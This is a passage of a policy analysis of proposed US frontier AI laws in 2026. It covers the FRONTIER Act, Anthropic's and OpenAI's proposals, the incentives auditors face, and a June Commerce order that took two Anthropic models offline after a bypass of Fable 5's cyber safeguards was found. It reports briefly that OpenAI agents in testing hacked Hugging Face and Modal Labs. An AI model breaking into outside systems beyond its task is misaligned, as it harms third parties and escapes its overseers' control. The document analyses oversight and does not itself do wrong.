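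### State laws as part of the price

The letter's last demand concerned preemption, in which a federal law stops states from enforcing their own laws. The Senate plan would have preempted state laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a bill in June that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish frontier AI frameworks that address catastrophic risk.

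The two parties could bargain over preemption. Cruz wants to end what he calls a patchwork of state laws, while many Democrats will give up state laws only in exchange for strong federal ones. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

Supporters of proof of safety would get more from the exchange under the Senate plan than under the House bill. A federal power to block dangerous models would go further than anything in SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. The House bill calls for the kind of public plan that SB 53 already requires, and in return New York could lose its faster incident reports, at least for three years. The Senate plan could still leave supporters worse off, because states would give up binding rules for a federal power that officials might never use. Trahan said that her House bill should "just be the start",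 but states would have to rely on Congress to pass any further rules.

Cantwell's own framework relies on strong federal standards and independent testing. She wants scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act would instead give private auditors a central role. Cantwell has not said publicly what should happen to a model that does badly in testing, so her plan could work like S. 5616 or S. 2938.

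### Why the talks stalled

On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold reported that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties, and he and Klobuchar ruled out any committee action before the 3 November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

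The short calendar and President Donald Trump both made agreement harder. The House planned to sit for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. That claim had some basis, because a government order had taken two Anthropic models offline in June without a new law. But Rozen read Trump's comments as a sign that he would not sign a bill, and senators had less reason to make painful compromises over one he might veto.

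Prospects for a law were no better in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Not all of the industry opposed a law. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) identified OpenAI as the most supportive of the Senate talks.

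### Forty-five days or a voluntary accord

On 29 September, Democrats tried to pass a bill without waiting for the talks. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those that posed an imminent threat to national security.

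Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with state rules, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China.

Warner had introduced a bill in July with a stricter trigger but a shorter wait. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This would include a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold misses, although a developer would have to understand the model's abilities to know whether the law applied. Developers would have to give the National Security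 Agency the model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

Early access is a much lighter duty than proof of safety because the developer has to wait but doesn't have to show that the model is safe. In 45 days, officials could repeat the automated virology tests and have biologists work with the model for two weeks, but they could not finish a months-long study of novices. If they were still unsure, the developer could release the model on day 46 unless it breached one of the board's standards. The board could have made the bill much stricter by requiring developers to demonstrate that risk was low, which may be why Cruz worried about the board's authority.

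Cruz's concern about judges is reasonable if the board could stop a release by itself, since a mistaken order could cost a company a lot. But Congress could have added court review without removing the 45 days of access, so his concern isn't a reason for officials to see a model any later.

While the Senate debated Warner's request, Trump had lunch with technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists steps for doing so. Johnson said it provided for internal controls and for internal and external review. The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump, when asked why the public should trust the companies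 to regulate themselves, said it was "because they're outstanding people".

Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing huge initial public offerings would put safety ahead of their market value. The accord gave no federal body the power to check whether he was right, but Congress could later make its promises binding, much as SB 53 did with companies' own safety plans.

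In the Washington Post that day, Hawley broke with most of his party by calling for mandatory testing before release. Two weeks earlier, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he and Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

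### Bans and emergency shutdowns

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November, Reason magazine reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Under a duty to demonstrate safety, a developer may release a powerful model if it shows that its safeguards work. Under a ban, safeguards make no difference, and the developer can only argue that its system falls outside the banned category. This is the inability argument, with all its weaknesses. A ban on AI that improves AI would also apply to work inside the company, which S. 5616 would not have restricted. Such a ban suits people who think that no safeguards would be good enough, but lawmakers would have to define the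 banned category very carefully, because AI already helps with ordinary research and programming.

Emergency powers instead let a model run until officials decide to stop it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed requiring a "kill switch" for powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The developer would have to show that it could turn the model off, but not that the model was safe before release. A shutdown could limit the damage from a visible failure, such as agents attacking outside computers. It would do little about a pathogen that somebody had already made with the model's help, and it could not switch off copies that thieves or ordinary users had downloaded.

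### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce S. 2938, Warner's bills and the Obernolte–Trahan bill. S. 5616 had already expired this way two weeks after Romney introduced it.

The new majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which should help proposals for independent testing and reduce the chance of a weak federal law that overrides state laws. Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a licensing law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. They will need many more if Trump vetoes it, because an override takes two-thirds of each house. Republicans may continue to ask for limits on state laws in return. A testing program like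 the one in S. 2938 looks easier to pass than a power to refuse models, because it already has a Republican sponsor and lets developers decide whether to release their models.

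## Private auditors: the FRONTIER Act and the companies' own proposals

Congress could also leave the judgement to private experts licensed by officials and paid by developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, takes this approach. Representative Obernolte introduced it in July, after publishing a draft with Representative Trahan in June. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their own plans in June. Both plans rely on outside evaluators, but they differ on whether a bad evaluation should be able to stop a release.

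### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties as a company grows.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; regularly send the Commerce Department a summary of risks from internal use |
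| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a licensed independent verification organization |

A company enters a tier only if it meets both financial conditions. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not face the licensed review, however dangerous its models were.

The framework covers much the same subjects as a plan under California's SB 53, but a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for it. The bill also counts the theft of a model or a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

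The computing threshold is a more serious weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover capable models that need less computing.

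### Following a plan and having a good one

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had "substantially complied" with their own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no license. A company with a reckless framework could pass by following it.

For very large developers, an independent verification organization would also judge whether the plan, the monitoring and the safeguards were good enough. To get a license, the organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods. The under secretary would have to find every part of those methods adequate. The organization would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose the license if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

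The organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrective action, and the organization would have a week after that to say whether the action was enough.

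The bill defines "good enough" to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In an invented example, a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily, even though its risk is 1,000 times the level that Wasil and colleagues use as an example. If a $20 million safeguard would halve the chance of the attack, Hand's negligence formula would require it because it would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, but the bill's definition would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

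The bill also doesn't forbid the release of a model that the assessor considers inadequately protected, although it sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failures such as not hiring an assessor or not answering a report. The department's regulations would have to say when corrective action becomes mandatory, and they might prohibit such releases.

### When the Commerce Department could step in

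If the organization decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. It would last up to 45 days, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could challenge it in court, but the order would normally stay in force during the case, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violators could be fined up to $10 million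 a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

How often the secretary could use this power depends on the bill's odd definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", so on a literal reading, any such risk that exists today is "present", even if an attack is years away. The secretary might then be able to stop the model whose virology results were inconclusive. But a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, and the model would then stay on sale.

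Whichever reading prevailed, officials and the President could not use any other law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would create a federal power to halt models while limiting the powers the government already has.

### What changed between June and July

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, was much longer and also covered jobs, education and research. Its rules for frontier developers differed from the July version's in several ways, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft shows.

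| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed review of adequacy | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Very large developers only |
| Who licenses reviewers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body | New under secretary of commerce |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None listed | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
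| State laws overridden | All laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The July bill is stricter about emergencies but requires fewer companies to have their plans reviewed for adequacy. Its limits on state laws are narrower but permanent. They seem to allow a state to pass a ban on unreasonable risk like the one in New York's original bill.

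The limits on state laws would take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year after that to publish their federal frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets of these limits. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its rule on safety plans up to a year before the federal rule applied.

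### Anthropic's four violations

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would therefore apply to a company that spends heavily before it has customers. The rules concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

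Every six months, the developer would publish a risk report on how much danger remains after safeguards. The report would cover models on sale and any substantially riskier internal model. The public version should allow an outsider to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as the full evidence would.

An independent evaluator would then get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, and would publish a review. METR's October review of Anthropic was a voluntary version of this, with less access. The evaluator would have to say whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the company's rating of any risk.

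A government agency would read these documents and look for four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the company's models, with their safeguards, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

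The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

The fourth violation applies only if someone finds that the risk is significant, and an evaluator who cannot tell has not made that finding. The developer of the model with inconclusive virology results could therefore release it, unless the agency decided that the evaluator had needed time for a study of novices. The rule also gives developers a reason to rate their own risks as low, since admitting a significant risk could lead to a ban.

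Anthropic offers several optional limits on the agency. For instance, the agency might have to sue before imposing any remedy, or hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under the most restrictive option, the agency "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk". Suppose government biologists know from secret intelligence that a terrorist group lacks only the kind of help a certain model provides. If the evaluator hasn't seen the intelligence and rates the risk as low, the agency could not act on what its own staff know.

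This limit would make it harder for officials to invent a danger in order to punish a company they dislike. Requiring the agency to persuade a judge would also guard against that, without making the government depend on a private evaluator's opinion.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The June framework would have required only a finding of "significant risk". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous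 model legally harder to stop than it is today.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legal language and left out some of what the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a company's draft can become the starting point for negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since said it will revise the text.

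### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not block the release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

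CAISI might recommend a study of novices for the model with inconclusive virology results, and the developer could decline and explain why. Declining would be legally risky, because OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harm, and a victim's lawyer would point to the rejected recommendation. But as with SB 1047, liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

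In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) points out that the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. OpenAI also wants private firms to audit companies' compliance every year and CAISI-certified firms to make periodic technical assessments. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to examine, a government team might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry.

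According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, says OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI might answer that it prefers a single federal rule, but Congress has not passed one.

### Limits on capability

In November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested something closer to proof of safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

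OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed a measure for such limits. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th word before seeing it, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores. (In practice, the calculation uses pieces of words.)

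Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies to do more of that training, and Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game.

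A rough estimate supports the first objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall. If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had a reason to work around the cap.

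Under this proposal, a company that could not show that its safeguards were adequate would have to stop, as under a proof-of-safety law. But Kaplan describes Pachocki's version as commitments that each company would make for itself. Unless an outsider judged the safeguards, each company would decide when its own evidence was good enough.

### Developers who choose and pay their auditors

Outside evaluators provide less assurance if developers can pick lenient ones. Suppose five qualified evaluators judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful safety plan. A developer that can consult all five before hiring one has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of finding at least one that approves. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by requiring evaluators to be licensed and sending their reports straight to officials, but the developer would still choose its evaluator. It might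 be able to tell from the candidates' methods and reputations which was the most lenient before any of them had written a report.

Fees create a related problem. There are about five frontier companies, so an evaluator might get most of its income from one of them. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit, but an auditor who expects to lose the contract over a strict report has much the same incentive to be lenient.

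Anthropic's framework suggests remedies for both problems. Agencies could rate evaluators on the rigor of their reasoning and randomly assign the best ones to developers. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

Pollution audits provide good evidence for this combination. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool, and subjected to surprise checks of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

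An AI regulator could copy the assignments and the fund more easily than the checks, because nobody can measure the true risk of a catastrophe the way a second team can remeasure a chimney. The FRONTIER Act would still let officials have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests.

The bill also protects licensed organizations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But an organization that was only careless could lose its license and reputation without having to pay damages.

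### What happened with the 737 MAX

Khan compares Anthropic's plan to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft. The FAA relies heavily on delegated review, which failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. One of these planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, who acted for the agency while Boeing paid their salaries.

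In its 2020 final report, the House transportation committee said that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators found that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments.

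The reviewers the FRONTIER Act would license should be more independent than these, because they would work for a separate organization. Delegation also has a better record than this one case suggests, since the FAA used it for decades while flying became far safer. Full government review might not have been enough either, because any reviewer depends on what the company reveals. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

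The case does show why a reviewer must be able to report directly to the government and must review the product again when it changes. The FRONTIER Act provides for both. If new abilities undermine an earlier favorable assessment, the organization must report that within seven days. Employees also need to be able to speak up safely, but the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection. After the crashes, Congress made the FAA approve Boeing's reviewers individually and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them.

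### Too few evaluators

Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but would still require developers to hire at least one within six months of a law's enactment. Early reviews might therefore be weak. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by starting the hiring requirement a year after the department licenses the first organization able to take on a client. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the first mandatory engagement might come 18 months after enactment or later. If no applicant ever qualified, the requirement would never begin.

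Both companies want public money to help evaluators get started. OpenAI would let CAISI give evaluators grants and would have them use AI for some of the work. Anthropic would also like the government to be able to do the evaluations itself. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on how many organizations have licenses and whether they are truly independent. Licensed organizations could subcontract specialized work, such as biology tests, as long as they remained responsible for the result.

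### Models that nobody releases

A rule triggered by release can miss the most capable models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and that the newest is well ahead of Fable 5.2. Models can also do harm during testing. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

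The mandatory CAISI evaluation in OpenAI's plan applies only before public release, so the plan relies on periodic assessments by certified firms to cover internal models. Anthropic's risk reports would cover the riskiest internal models, but only every six months, and all three of Anthropic's unreleased models appeared within four months.

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest, because it extends review by a licensed organization to internal use and lets the secretary suspend a model while the developer is still building it. But the organization gets access to information only when it asks, and the bill does not expressly require developers to tell it about a new internal model. Congress could require developers to do so before employees or other AI systems start using the model, so that the organization could examine it first.

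## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a law written for exports to issue an order that led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. At the time, Congress was debating whether to create a power to halt AI models. The department withdrew the order 18 days later without having published the standard it applied.

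### From a voluntary system to an order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave national security and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them.

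The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the disclaimer did not rule out what happened ten days later.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

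Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. By that account, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models.

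At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before giving either model to anyone abroad, or to anyone in the United States who was not a citizen or permanent resident, including its own employees. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

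### What each side says happened

The administration says it tried to avoid the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's charge that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

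A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to act and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow and said that the bypass exposed only minor weaknesses in other software, which several public models could also find.

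The two accounts of the warning may differ less than they seem to, because the company could have spent hours on the phone that day and still have heard nothing before then. The dispute over severity matters more, and the public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other developers, reproduced the results in Amazon's report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter saying that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

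Officials may have had information about misuse of the bypass that they did not publish. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the subject with the company.

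Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, all new releases would halt. A rough calculation supports this. If 5,000 people independently attack a model's safeguards, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a narrow bypass, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. METR's example framework for the EU Code avoids this problem because its test is whether a model withstands thousands of hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 would have passed.

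### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

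The department often sends such "is informed" letters, for instance to stop a company from selling chipmaking equipment to a particular Chinese buyer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the tool is familiar but the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

The main legal difficulty is that customers never receive the model. They send prompts to computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and get answers back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

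The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the order with the rules for ordinary software. Giving a foreign citizen in the United States the source code of a controlled program counts as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the code. The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But like working backwards from a program, that is a laborious way to recover a technology from its output, so the comparison favours Anthropic.

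Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, found a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might be a controlled export. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them, which was the point in dispute.

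The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict ordinary use of the models at all, Gizmodo reported. If he was right, Anthropic shut off more than it had to, but few companies would risk prosecution to test that theory.

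Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case in July, after Anthropic had restored access, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

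### What Anthropic had to do to get the models back

Officials reportedly wanted safeguards at first that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. The final terms were much easier to meet.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, as did Anthropic's foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials trusted the people who would use it.

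Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Testers at the Commerce Department's CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that was already true of the old safeguards, it is unclear what the company had failed to show on 12 June.

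Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. If the department had published such a scale beforehand, the two sides could have tested the first of these measures by giving the same tasks to other models.

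### OpenAI's staged release

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices asked OpenAI that month, rather than ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

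OpenAI complied on 26 June, although it had concluded that the model was below its own Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company called the restriction a short-term step and argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI later released the model more widely.

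OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, argues that the June order made the voluntary system coercive in practice.

### The order against the five questions

1. **Who bears the burden of proof?** Lutnick did not have to persuade anyone before he acted. Once he had, Anthropic had to persuade him.
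2. **What standard must the developer meet?** The regulation refers to an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, and the department did not publish any test for deciding when a model poses one. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 was not due until August.
3. **What evidence counts?** No rule specified it. The decision followed a report from one company, and Anthropic said that it had received no written evidence from the government.
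4. **Who decides, and when?** Lutnick signed the order three days after the release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the other departments that review license applications, according to S&P Global.
5. **What happens on failure?** Anthropic lost the right to offer the models to foreigners and risked prosecution if it continued. The 30 June letter provided for no notice, hearing or appeal if the department imposed the requirement again.

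Four House members from both parties raised many of the same questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

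A discretionary power can also miss dangerous models. An official who heard about the inconclusive virology results and worried might have ordered that model offline overnight. But nobody had a duty to look at the results, and the classified test in Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking.

### The case against a discretionary power

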